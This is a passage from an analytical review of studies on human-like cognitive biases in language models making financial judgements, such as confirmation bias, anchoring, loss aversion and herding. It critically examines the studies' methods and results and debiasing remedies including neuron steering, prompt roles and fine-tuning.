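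If a model is 80 per cent confident and an adviser with 70 per cent accuracy disagrees, the odds should fall from 4 to 1 to:

4 × 3/7 = 12/7

That is a confidence of 63 per cent, or a drop of 17 percentage points. Confirmation bias would make the drop too small. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, showed the opposite pattern when it couldn't see its earlier answer. It lowered its confidence by an average of 2.58 times the correct amount, which would take it to about 37 per cent in this example. When the adviser agreed, the change was only 1.1 times the correct size.

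When given opposing advice, the model changed its answer 39 per cent of the time if the conversation showed its earlier answer, compared with 85 per cent if that answer was hidden. Showing the answer raised the model's confidence by about 21 points even when the adviser offered no opinion. The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to a different model. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, because it favours the model's own earlier choice.

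Estimating city latitudes differs from analysing investments, and a model may defer more to another model's advice than to a list of arguments. Still, whether a model's earlier answer is hidden or visible matters for finance. Lee and colleagues' prompts don't show the model any earlier recommendation, so their test is closer to the hidden condition. A chatbot that recommended a share ten messages ago, and still has that recommendation in its context, might be considerably harder to persuade.

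He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used a test that doesn't require knowing the correct weight of each piece of evidence. If you can already predict that you will be more confident tomorrow, you should be more confident today. Changes in a rational belief should therefore be unpredictable from the belief itself. The score is the slope β₁ in:

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × starting belief

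A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise and low beliefs tend to fall. The researchers tested six models on forecasting questions, debates from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView and decisions about academic papers. Another model estimated the belief expressed at each step of the reasoning. The slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt when a model reasoned step by step on its own.

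A positive slope is better evidence of confirmation bias than a low flip rate. A belief that is simply too strong should produce a negative slope, because good evidence would tend to pull it back towards the middle. The effects are modest, though. On forecasting questions, the slope was 0.035 for Llama 4 Scout and 0.034 for DeepSeek-V3, so a starting belief of 90 per cent would gain only about 1.4 points more per step than one of 50 per cent. The slope could also come from writing style, since a model that opens cautiously and concludes firmly would get a positive slope even if its opinion stayed the same throughout.

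### Weighing the two sides differently

The other approach is to check whether a model gives the same kind of evidence more weight when it supports the favoured side. Park and colleagues came close to doing this. They gave five open models four arguments about a stock, varied the mix from all bearish (for selling) to all bullish (for buying), and fitted a curve to the scores:

π = tanh(k(x − δ))

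The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The variable x is the balance of the arguments, taken to run from −1 (all bearish) to 1 (all bullish). The parameter k is the model's sensitivity to that balance, and δ is the balance at which the model is equally likely to buy or sell.

The curve fitted extremely well, and it has a simple interpretation. It is equivalent to:

ln(chance of "buy" ÷ chance of "sell") = 2k(x − δ)

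Replacing a bearish argument with a bullish one therefore always shifts the log-odds by the same amount, as in Bayes' rule. Qwen3 8B had a δ of −0.35 and a k of 1.81, so it would still buy about 36 per cent of the time when given three bearish arguments and one bullish one. A neutral model with the same sensitivity would buy about 14 per cent of the time.

The experiment doesn't show whether Qwen has a strong prior or just gives bullish arguments more weight. The total number of arguments was always four, so every swap removed one bearish argument and added one bullish one. If Qwen had no prior and only gave bullish arguments more weight, the points would still lie on the same kind of curve, moved to the left.

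Researchers could distinguish a strong prior from unequal weighting of evidence by varying the total number of arguments while keeping the two sides balanced. A model with a strong prior and equal weights should buy at the same rate whether it sees one, two or four arguments on each side, because the arguments always cancel. A model that gives bullish arguments more weight should buy more often as the number of arguments grows. Researchers would then need to repeat the test with companies the model tends not to buy, where extra weight on bearish arguments would indicate confirmation bias and extra weight on bullish ones would indicate general optimism.

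### Adjusting a single neuron

Park and colleagues mainly wanted to control a model's lean towards buying or selling. They did this by changing one neuron, one of the many thousands of numbers each layer calculates as it processes a word.

To find the neuron, they first looked for candidates where a small change would most affect the model's preference for "buy" over "sell". They then added different amounts to each candidate's value and measured the scores on half of the stocks. They chose the neuron whose settings best produced the intended scores on the other half. In all five models, the chosen neuron was in the middle or later layers, and adding more to its value moved the score steadily in one direction.

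The table compares this adjustment, set to make each model neutral, with three changes to the prompt. One told the model what earlier tests had found about its lean, another gave it the role of an impartial analyst, and the third removed the company's name. The figures, converted from the paper's scores, are the share of "buy" answers, so 50 per cent is neutral.

| Model | Unchanged model | Neuron adjusted | Told about its lean | Impartial role | Name removed |
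|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 79% | 50% | 75% | 64% | 70% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 81% | 49% | 23% | 41% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 55% | 51% | 84% | 52% | 51% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 50% | 50% | 93% | 67% | 65% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 49% | 49% | 100% | 75% | 83% |

The prompts were unreliable and sometimes made the bias much worse. Mistral was almost neutral initially, but answered "buy" every time after a prompt described its lean. The comparison gives the neuron an advantage, however, because the researchers tuned its setting to reach neutral on this same test and didn't tune the prompts.

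The last column also tests Lee and colleagues' explanation that the lean comes from knowledge about each company. If that were right, the lean should disappear when the name is removed. That happened with Llama, but Qwen kept most of its lean, and Gemma and Mistral developed a new one. The prompt without names also told models to rely only on the evidence, so removing the name wasn't the only change. Even so, a preference for particular companies can't fully explain the lean.

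The adjustment changed 30 per cent of Qwen's decisions, 33 per cent of Llama's and 21 per cent of DeepSeek's. Gemma and Mistral needed no adjustment. The scores for Qwen and Llama changed by about as much as they could with that many altered decisions, so nearly all of those decisions must have gone from "buy" to "sell". Changing only about 4 per cent of DeepSeek's decisions would have been enough to produce its change in score, so most of its altered decisions cancelled one another out.

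The neuron moved the point at which the adjusted models switch from selling to buying, but the models still responded to evidence. Qwen's δ went from −0.35 to 0.02, while its sensitivity k rose slightly, from 1.81 to 1.98. The other two adjusted models showed a similar pattern.

Side effects on seven general and financial benchmarks were small. The largest fall was 1.6 percentage points, and no loss of accuracy was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Qwen's TruthfulQA score rose by up to 4 points as the model became more bearish, and Llama showed a smaller version of the same trend. The neuron may control something broader than bullishness about shares, such as a tendency to accept appealing claims.

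Changing the neuron also affected how Qwen did research. Park and colleagues had it search the transcripts of companies' earnings calls, choose passages to read and write a short investment memo. With the neuron set to neutral for this task, bearish emphasis rose by 88 per cent in its searches, 41 per cent in the passages it opened and 74 per cent in its memos. Looking mainly for evidence that suits your view is confirmation bias in Wason's sense. A flip rate can't detect this because the person running the test chooses the evidence. But changing the neuron might just make Qwen's wording more negative, including in its searches.

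This tool is promising but fairly narrow. It requires access to the model's internal workings, and its neutral setting was three times as large for the research task as for the original test. It also shifts the model's overall lean towards buying or selling, so it isn't designed to remove a preference for technology companies over banks.

### Having a view and being told about one

MFMD-Scen's confirmation bias scenarios barely changed the models' average scores on true claims, but they don't test whether models defend their own views. In the implicit retail version, Liu and colleagues tell the model that it "already believes this company is exceptionally strong", but they never name the company, and the claims aren't about it. By contrast, Lee and colleagues' models showed preferences about real companies without being told to, and then read arguments about those same companies.

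One of He and colleagues' prompts told models to stick to their initial beliefs. On forecasting questions, this instruction doubled the average slope for step-by-step reasoning, from about 0.03 to 0.06. Across all the experiments, the average rose only from 0.075 to 0.082, well within the margin of error. Only three slopes in step-by-step reasoning were negative, and all three came from models given this instruction when judging academic papers.

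For a direct comparison, researchers could choose a company on which the model is neutral and put Liu and colleagues' sentence, with the company's name filled in, before the balanced arguments. They could then compare the answers with those for a company the model already favours. If the sentence raises the share of "buy" answers by the same amount with one argument on each side as with four, the model has adopted the opinion it was given. If the effect grows with the number of arguments, the model has also adopted the bias.

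## Which biases carry over, and in which models

A language model can show some human biases without showing others. For example, it can weigh gains and losses almost equally and still anchor on an irrelevant number. Bini and colleagues found that as models become newer and larger, their preferences become more human-like and their beliefs more rational. This pattern describes the models they tested fairly well, but it doesn't predict the results of later studies well.

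### Sixteen questions for twelve models

Bini and colleagues took 16 questions from psychology, six about preferences and ten about beliefs, and asked each of 12 models every question 100 times. They tested three models from each of four families (GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama): a large model, a smaller one of roughly the same generation and an older one. All were released between 2022 and 2024. They classed each answer as rational, human-like (the irrational answer most people give) or neither.

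The older Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the large Claude 3 Opus to four. Gemini 1.0 Pro usually gave correct answers to two of the ten belief questions, Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten.

The table shows how often the four large models gave the human-like answer to the preference questions and to two of the belief questions.

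| Question | Human-like answer | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahneman and Tversky's paired gambles | Safe with gains, risky with losses | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 | Refuse | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
| 0.1% chance of winning (or losing) $5,000, or a sure $5 gain (or loss) | Gamble to win, pay to avoid the loss | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
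| Five-minute drive to save $5 | Go for a $15 calculator but not a $125 one | 81% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| $100, or $110 a day later | Take the $100 today, but wait if both are a month away | 0% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Bet on an urn with a known or an unknown mix of colours | Always choose the known mix | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wheel of fortune (anchoring) | Estimate moves towards the number | 0% | 57% | 0% | 100% |
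| Wason's four cards (confirmation bias) | Fail to look for a counterexample | 0% | 0% | 0% | 76% |

Becoming "more human-like" meant different things in different models. Claude and Gemini usually refused the favourable bet, while GPT-4 and Llama always accepted it. No large model answered the way people do about tiny probabilities. There were only six preference questions, so changing one answer makes a big difference to a model's total.

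The anchoring question was easier than the original experiment because the models saw both 10 and 65 in the same prompt, while Tversky and Kahneman's participants each saw only one number from the wheel. A model could avoid the bias by repeating its first estimate.

### Forecasts and price charts

Bini and colleagues also tested six of the models on two tasks closer to an investor's work. In the forecasting task, a model saw a chart of 40 past values and predicted later ones. The values followed a simple rule:

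next value = ρ × current value + random shock

The number ρ (rho) measures how long a movement lasts. When ρ is 0, the current value doesn't help predict the next one, and when ρ is 1, the current value is the best forecast of the next one. If ρ is 0.4 and the current value is 50, the best forecast is 20. Someone who consistently forecasts 35 in that case is acting as if ρ were 0.7.

GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash overestimated ρ, especially when it was low, as people do. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to the true value when forecasting one step ahead, but they also overestimated it when forecasting five steps ahead.

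Tiny forecast errors could account for some of the bias measured five steps ahead. If ρ is 0.2 and the current value is 50, the best five-step forecast is 50 × 0.2⁵, or 0.016. A forecast of 0.5 is nearly as good, since the random shocks have a standard deviation of 20, but it implies a ρ of about 0.4. Oddly, describing the rule to the large models made their one-step forecasts more biased, whereas the same information makes no difference to people.

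In the investing task, the models saw price charts for 1,000 American stocks and decided how much of a 1,000-unit budget to put into each. An algorithm estimated which daily returns would draw the eye most. People tend to invest more when those returns are good, even after accounting for other features of the chart.

Bini and colleagues conclude that larger models behave more like people here, because eye-catching returns had a more positive effect on their investments than on those of smaller models. The difference was statistically significant for Claude and Gemini but not for GPT. However, the effect in the smaller models was zero or negative. Adding the difference to it gives a total effect of about +0.017 for Claude 3 Opus, −0.002 for GPT-4 and −0.008 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Only Claude 3 Opus showed the human pattern on this measure, though the other two mostly no longer showed the opposite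 pattern.

This may also be a belief rather than a preference, because a dramatic jump on a chart might change what a model expects the stock to do next.

### Is it size or generation?

The large models were 27 percentage points more likely than the older ones to give a human-like answer to a preference question, and 41 points more likely to give a rational answer to a belief question. The differences between the large and smaller models were 22 points on preference questions, which wasn't statistically significant, and 24 points on belief questions.

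These comparisons don't separate size from generation very well. The large GPT, Claude and Gemini models have five to ten times as many parameters as their predecessors, according to the paper's estimates, most of which are unofficial. Only the two Llama models are the same size. The "smaller" GPT model, GPT-4o, is newer than GPT-4 and scores slightly higher on the general ability test the paper lists, and its size is unpublished.

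Knipper and colleagues allow a cleaner comparison because their 45 models include seven sizes of Qwen2.5. They wrote 220 decision scenarios, made 25 versions of each by changing the details, and varied how much guidance the prompt gave. The share of biased answers ranged from 17.8 per cent for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3 per cent for the smallest Qwen2.5. The table gives the percentages for some of the models, where B stands for billions of parameters.

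| Model | Anchoring | Confirmation bias | Prospect theory bias | Average of all eight biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 44 | 60 | 59 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42 | 5 | 38 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 28 | 8 | 34 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 24 | 9 | 37 | 31 |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning) | 22 | 1 | 23 | 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 21 | 1 | 25 | 18 |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 28 | 3 | 19 | 18 |

Larger models were less biased up to about 32 billion parameters, but beyond that, size did not reduce bias further on average. Some of the early improvement may reflect better comprehension, since a model that picks at random between two options will look biased about half the time. QwQ, a reasoning model, was considerably less biased than the Qwen2.5 model of the same size.

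According to the paper, larger models reduce bias by up to 39.5 per cent. That figure matches the gap in percentage points between the worst model and o4-mini. OpenAI hasn't published o4-mini's size, so the figure isn't a reliable estimate of the effect of model size.

The prospect theory column also goes against Bini and colleagues' pattern, because the larger Qwen models gave fewer human-like answers to these preference questions than the smallest one did. But the two studies use different standards to judge cautious choices, so their results aren't directly comparable.

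### Does financial training make the biases worse?

Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Rational Investors?*, found signs that models trained on financial text judge investments less rationally than other models. They tested 23 models, most of them Chinese and five with special financial training, using a set of measures they call Financial Bias Indicators.

They use "anchoring" to mean that a model scores the same event differently when the company's name changes, not that a number influences its answer. They inserted the names of 600 Chinese companies in turn into 24 news events and ten exchanges between companies and investors, and had each model score the results. For example, they would count it as anchoring if a fine worth 5 per cent of a company's market value got a different score under a different name. This is closer to Lee and colleagues' test of models' existing views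 of companies. Some differences may be reasonable, because the same event can matter more to a bank than to a steelmaker.

Zhou and colleagues also measure loss aversion in an unusual way, using 100 multiple-choice questions about possible losses, on subjects such as car insurance and gambling, to check whether a model prefers cautious or risky answers. GPT-4 was among the models that showed a strong bias. But choices between losses alone can't show loss aversion, because they don't compare losses with gains. A cautious model could look loss-averse on this measure, even though people usually take risks to avoid losses. Many models' risk choices changed noticeably when the questions were translated from Chinese into English.

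The best evidence on financial training comes from comparing FinQwen, a finance model, with the general-purpose Qwen-14B. FinQwen's scores were less stable and more extreme. The researchers suggest that flattering research reports in the training data may partly explain this.

Other results make the conclusion less secure. Among five models examined more closely, the average variance of the scores was 0.6 for GLM-4, 14.0 for the finance model Xuanyuan2-6B and 28.1 for Baichuan2-7B, so the most biased of the five was a general model with no special financial training. Three of the five finance models also belong to the Xuanyuan family, so a problem with that family could be mistaken for an effect of financial training. Zhou and colleagues also use the spread of a finance model's scores to measure overconfidence, so the same unstable scores can count as two biases.

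### Why would preferences and beliefs diverge?

Bini and colleagues offer two untested conjectures. The first is that developers increasingly train models on human feedback, which makes the models' preferences more human-like. But all 12 models received this training, including the older ones that gave fewer human-like answers. This conjecture holds only if the newer models received more of it or responded to it differently, and the study doesn't measure either.

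*Mind the (DH) Gap!* compared related open models at different stages of training and found that training for mathematical reasoning made the main difference to their choices between gambles, while the other stages seemed to matter little. Weaker evidence from Itzhak and colleagues, also from open models, points to pretraining instead.

The second conjecture, that more data and computing power help with belief questions, is plausible, and the one-step forecasts support it. But the improvement could also come from better training methods.

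Models may also have memorized the questions in training. Bini and colleagues kept the psychologists' wording almost unchanged, and their prompts include the problem about whether Linda is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller, which textbooks have discussed for decades.

Memorization alone could produce the split between preferences and beliefs. Textbooks that discuss the Linda problem give the right answer and explain that the popular one is wrong. When they discuss a choice between two gambles, neither choice is wrong on its own, so they usually report which one most people preferred. A model that reproduced this material would look rational on questions about beliefs while showing the same preferences as most people.

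The evidence for this is indirect and mixed. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* used gambles similar to the classic ones but not copied from them, and none of the leading models' choices closely resembled those of 360 human participants (the highest correlation was 0.42). But the forecasting task used freshly simulated data, so memory can't explain why the larger models did better there. Llama 3 70B also failed Wason's card problem three times out of four, even though that problem is famous too.

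Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that papers about biases can become "self-fulfilling prophecies". But they put the papers' abstracts in the prompt, which doesn't show how training on the same papers affects a model. None of these studies runs the obvious test, which would be to compare a famous question with an unfamiliar version that has the same structure.

### Does the split predict other results?

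Most of the later evidence on loss aversion goes against the pattern's prediction that newer models should behave more like people. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose almost as if to maximise the average payoff, with correlations of 0.86 to 1 with that standard. The correlations for conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were below 0.5. The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, but Marks and Vollberg's estimates for recent models also showed very little loss aversion. On Kraishan's scale, where 1 is the largest possible shift in the human direction, loss aversion averaged −0.59, though scores varied a great deal between questions.

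Huang and colleagues found less anchoring in stronger models, as the split predicts for a belief bias, but it hasn't gone away. All seven models Kraishan tested, including GPT-5.1, anchored in the human direction, with average shifts between 0.11 and 0.20. *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of the same four models that Yee and Koh used, with scenarios designed to catch stereotyped answers. The models passed 79 to 88 per cent of the loss aversion tests but only 8 to 18 per cent of the anchoring tests. That is nearly the reverse of what the split predicts, although each bias had only ten scenarios.

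The most recent evidence is from *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026), which tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models searched small collections of documents about fictional people and events, so they couldn't rely on remembered answers. The first page of results contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. Xiao and Yu swapped the order of the documents supporting the right and wrong answers and called the effect anchoring, though it is an order effect.

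Putting the misleading document first made GPT-5.6 Sol 45.5 percentage points more likely to adopt the wrong answer. The increase was 33 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, the faster and less capable version. It was 26 points for Claude Opus 5 and 21 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More capable models were not more resistant. Some trust in the order may be sensible, since search engines usually try to put the best results first.

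The errors also arose in different ways. When the misleading document came first, Opus 5 opened the document supporting the right answer in only 58 of 200 trials, but never adopted the wrong answer when it did. GPT-5.6 Sol opened it in 193 trials and still adopted the wrong answer in 69 per cent of them. When Xiao and Yu put the full text of all the evidence in the prompt, they detected an order effect in only one of the ten models. That version removed the need to search but also changed other things, so it doesn't isolate the cause.

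Confirmation bias is harder to assess because the studies test such different things. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro always solved Wason's card problem, which involves choosing the cards that could disprove a rule, but they had no opinion about the cards to defend. The later models that Lee and colleagues tested had opinions about companies and often kept them, though, as explained earlier, this doesn't by itself prove bias.

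Xiao and Yu had the user suggest a wrong answer before the model began searching. This lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 42 points but had no clear effect on Claude Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5.6 Sol was also 41 points less likely to find any document that contradicted the suggestion, which seems to have affected what it searched for. This suggests that leading models of about the same generation can differ widely on this bias.

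Bini and colleagues didn't test herding. If herding counts as a belief bias, newer models should be better at judging how much weight to give other people's opinions. The results are mixed. The newest models Galanis tested were better at pooling information in most types of market, but GPT-5 followed false analyst ratings far more often than the much smaller Gemma 7B.

Whether the prompt contains everything needed to calculate the answer may be a better guide than the split between reasoning and conversational models. A bet with stated odds does, and reasoning models handle such bets very well. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, all the leading models moved away from the highest average payoff when they saw a list of past outcomes instead of the odds, and the conversational models moved much further. The biases also persist in decisions that no formula can settle, such as how to treat a stray number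 or which document to open. This is only a rough rule, because the models in Hansen and Lee's trading game could have calculated the solution but often calculated the wrong thing.

### Which generations the studies cover

| Study | Models tested | Newest models included | Type of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 23 | GPT-4, GLM-4 | Financial news and risk choices |
| Bini and colleagues | 12 | GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Classic questions, forecasts, investing |
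| Knipper and colleagues | 45 | GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General decisions |
| *Mind the (DH) Gap!* | 20 | GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gambles |
| Kraishan | 7 | GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Management decisions |
| Xiao and Yu | 10 | Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Searching documents |

The two studies with the most financial material tested the oldest models. No published study appears to have repeated Bini and colleagues' experiments with models from late 2026. Xiao and Yu tested the models closest to that date, but their tasks aren't financial and don't test preferences, so they can't show whether newer models' choices are still becoming more human-like.

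## What reduces the biases

Most attempts to reduce these biases change the prompt, because that takes little effort and works with any model. A few retrain the model. The gains so far are mostly modest, and several remedies made some models worse. A remedy can also lower the measured bias while making the model less useful, so tests need to measure both.

### Telling the model to be rational

Bini and colleagues prefaced their questions with a sentence asking the model to "think of yourself as a rational investor" who uses expected utility. Across their 12 models, the share of rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 points on belief questions, though the second increase is only weakly significant. Human-like answers to the preference questions fell by about 4 points, a small drop given that more than half the answers to many of these questions were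 human-like without the added sentence.

The added sentence is a role scenario, since it tells the model who it is and gives no new information about the bet. Another version asked the model to think of itself as a real-world retail investor, and rational answers to preference questions fell by 3.9 points. The two roles moved the models about equally far in opposite directions. The improvement therefore comes from the scenario, and the original bias returns when the sentence is removed. The role could also affect other tasks, such as fact-checking, because the same kind of text lowered true-claim scores in MFMD-Scen.

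Bini and colleagues suggest that the rational role works by making models more confident and more analytical. With that role, models were 11.4 points more likely to label their own reasoning as analytical, and the role's effect on rational answers nearly vanished after controlling for this label and for confidence. But in the published example prompt, the model gives its choice first and the label last. A model that has been told it is rational and has just given a rational answer will naturally call its reasoning analytical, so the label is weak evidence about what produced the choice.

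Adding detailed instructions to the rational role didn't improve the answers. On three questions about prospect theory, Bini and colleagues added a four-step procedure: list the possible levels of wealth, work out the utility of each, weight them by probability and add them up. The share of rational answers was about 10 percentage points lower than with the role alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The output format may partly explain this result. If the researchers kept the format of their example, the models had to choose an option before doing the calculation, and then had at most 50 words for the explanation.

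Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 points, even though the prompt ended by telling the models to avoid the mistakes it described. Bini and colleagues blame information overload, but the four-step procedure was also long and did less damage. The models more likely copied the behaviour in the summary, as GPT-4o seemed to do when Yechiam and Tarabeih showed it an abstract about loss aversion.

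Warning a model about one specific error can reduce bias more than assigning it a role. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, tested Qwen3-32B for extrapolation, the tendency to expect recent trends to continue. They had the model forecast real monthly share returns and number series like those in Bini and colleagues' forecasting task, where ρ measures how long a movement lasts.

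| | Overreaction, ρ = 0 | Overreaction, ρ = 1 | Weight on last month's share return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | −0.456 | −0.260 | 0.394 |
| "Rational investor" role | −0.472 | −0.255 | 0.430 |
| Warning about extrapolation | −0.438 | −0.150 | 0.234 |
| Further training | −0.073 | −0.027 | −0.120 |

An overreaction score of −0.456 means that when the model raised its forecast by 10, the new forecast was on average about 4.6 too high. A weight of 0.394 means that if last month's return was 10 percentage points higher, the forecast for next month rose by about 4 points. The role did not improve the forecasts for the number series and made the share forecasts slightly worse. This fits Hansen and Lee's finding that general instructions to make a profit barely changed how models traded. The warning, which defined extrapolation and told the model to avoid it, cut the weight on the last return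 by about two-fifths but barely improved the forecasts for the series with ρ = 0.

### Supplying financial knowledge

Zhou and colleagues tried four remedies on five models and report cutting bias by 68 per cent in the most biased model. Their Financial Bias Indicators measure how a model's score for a news event changes with the company's name. They asked the model to reason before scoring, had it screen out irrelevant text first, or replaced the company's name. For the fourth remedy, they searched 200,000 cause-and-effect statements from past financial reports, such as poor sales leading to losses, and added four relevant ones to the prompt.

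The table shows the average variance of the scores, where lower means that the company's name mattered less.

| Model | No remedy | Reason first | Screen the text | Replace the name | Add causal knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 | 0.6 | 5.4 | 3.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| ChatGLM3-Turbo | 1.1 | 5.7 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| MiniCPM-2B | 1.4 | 7.0 | 8.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Xuanyuan2-6B | 14.0 | 6.7 | 9.8 | 1.2 | 10.1 |
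| Baichuan2-7B | 28.1 | 12.7 | 26.0 | 12.7 | 8.8 |

The 68 per cent figure is the fall in the variance of Baichuan2-7B's scores, from 28.1 to 8.8. Variance is in squared units, which makes the change look bigger than it is. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) fell by 44 per cent, from about 5.3 points to 3.0 on Zhou and colleagues' scale from −10 to +10. That is still a large spread for the same piece of news.

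The remedies often made already stable models less stable. Reasoning before answering made GLM-4's variance nine times as large, and adding causal knowledge doubled ChatGLM3-Turbo's. A developer who applied either remedy without first measuring the model's bias could easily introduce bias.

Some of the variance that the remedies reduced may be noise rather than bias. If every company's name gets the same replacement, all the prompts about an event become identical, and any remaining variance is noise. On that assumption, nearly half of Baichuan's original variance was noise. Causal knowledge brought the variance below the noise level, so it must have made the model's answers more consistent in general.

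Lower variance doesn't necessarily make a model's answers better, since a model that scored every event 0 would have no variance but would be useless to an investor. Zhou and colleagues wanted to preserve the models' general abilities, but their main results measure only variance, so they don't show whether the models still interpreted the news correctly or performed as well as before on other tasks.

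### Deleting opinions from the input

To stop models from copying opinions, *Fin-Bias* deletes the analyst's rating and every sentence that contains a strongly subjective word. It identifies these words with a dictionary that marks several thousand words by how subjective they are.

The table shows how often the models' ratings matched the shares' later performance. The last column gives the results for a training method, described below, that was tested on three of the models.

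| Model | Full report | Rating deleted | Subjective sentences deleted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33.0% | 33.6% | 34.2% | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 33.0% | 33.9% | 35.9% | not tested |
| Gemma 2 27B | 32.6% | 32.3% | 36.2% | not tested |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.1% | 34.2% | 36.5% | 38.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.4% | 27.5% | 34.9% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2 7B | 33.1% | 27.1% | 33.8% | 35.2% |

In the paper, most open models gained about 2 to 4 points compared with deleting the rating alone, while GPT-5 gained about 0.5. Llama 3 and Qwen2 gained about 7 points on that comparison, but only because deleting the rating had made them much worse. Compared with the full report, Llama 3 gained 1.5 points and Qwen2 gained 0.7.

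All of these figures are still below the 40 per cent for always answering "neutral", and a model can raise its accuracy just by giving that answer more often. If a model's answers have nothing to do with returns, its expected accuracy is:

accuracy = 30% + 10% × share of "neutral" answers

Such a model would reach 34.2 per cent accuracy if 42 per cent of its answers were neutral, and 36.5 per cent if 65 per cent were. Deleting an analyst's enthusiasm could plausibly increase the share of neutral answers, since it leaves fewer reasons to answer "bullish". The accuracy figures therefore can't show whether the filter helped any model to analyse a company. Counting how often each model gave each answer would help to settle this.

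The filter also deletes facts. In the published example about Oracle, it removes a plain list of Oracle's software products and the sentence explaining that Oracle would gain TikTok's cloud business and a stake in the company, the main commercial point of the deal. But it keeps the non-neutral statement that TikTok "has already been called out" for adapting its algorithm to Chinese government policies. Subjective words are a poor guide to whether a sentence contains information. For example, an analyst's worry that Oracle has no experience in social media is both an opinion and a relevant fact.

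A useful control would be to delete the same number of sentences at random. If accuracy rose as much, the improvement would come more from shortening the reports than from removing opinions.

### Training a model to prefer independent answers

The training method in *Fin-Bias* is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. The training data consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Training adjusts the model to make the preferred answer more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was in the original model. For each pair, it tries to increase:

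ln(new probability of preferred ÷ old probability) − ln(new probability of rejected ÷ old probability)

If the preferred answer becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, this comes to ln 2 + ln 2, or about 1.39. Another setting controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Unlike the RLHF described earlier, DPO doesn't need a separate reward model.

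The prompt is the full analyst report. A model writes the rejected, "herded" answer by following the analyst's logic. For the preferred, "independent" answer, a model reads the report without the analyst's opinions, together with the rating that the market later proved right, and argues for that rating.

The preferred answers therefore contain hindsight. Whether Oracle's shares did well or badly, a similar argument can be made that the report pointed to that result. Real analysts don't know the outcome when they write, and often nothing in the report could have revealed it. Training on such arguments may teach a model to give confident explanations of unpredictable events.

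Knowing the outcome also affects which ratings the model learns to give. The analysts were right about a third of the time, so the preferred answer should disagree with them in about two-thirds of pairs. In the rest, both answers give the same rating, so the preferred answer never agrees with the analyst when the rejected one disagrees. A model could therefore do well in training by learning to disagree, without learning anything about companies.

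The trained models reached 35.2 to 38.2 per cent. By the formula above, answering "neutral" 82 per cent of the time would give 38.2 per cent without any insight. The method description also doesn't mention a separate set of reports for testing. If the same reports appeared in both training and testing, the models had already seen the outcomes. Extensive memorisation seems unlikely, because it should have pushed accuracy well above 40 per cent. The results for the trained models cover only accuracy, so they don't show whether training reduced the original problem of following false ratings.

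### Training on correct forecasts

Gao and colleagues ran a cleaner training experiment. For the number series, they trained Qwen3-32B on about 30,000 examples in which the correct answer was the mathematically best forecast, then tested it on series it hadn't seen. They kept the model's original weights fixed and trained only a small set of added weights, usually less than 1 per cent of the total. The whole process cost a few hundred dollars.

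After training, overreaction fell to between −0.073 and −0.027, no longer statistically different from zero. This is the strongest result among these remedies, and the test has the advantage of a known right answer. But the test used the same kind of series as the training, so it doesn't show that training would stop an analyst's rating or an irrelevant number from influencing the model.

Share returns have no known best forecast, so Gao and colleagues trained on actual returns, as *Fin-Bias* did. But they trained on returns from 2001 to 2011, used those from 2012 to 2015 to decide when to stop training, and tested on those from 2016 to 2024. The prompts contained no company names or dates, and the target was only a number, with no argument written in hindsight.

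Training changed the weight on the last month's return from 0.394 to −0.120, so the model now expected recent winners to do worse. Gao and colleagues attribute this to a real tendency of monthly returns to reverse. That tendency justifies some negative weight, but −0.120 is right only if returns in the test years reversed about that strongly. If the reversal was weaker, the trained model overestimated it, though this error was smaller than the original error in the other direction.

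### When the correction goes too far

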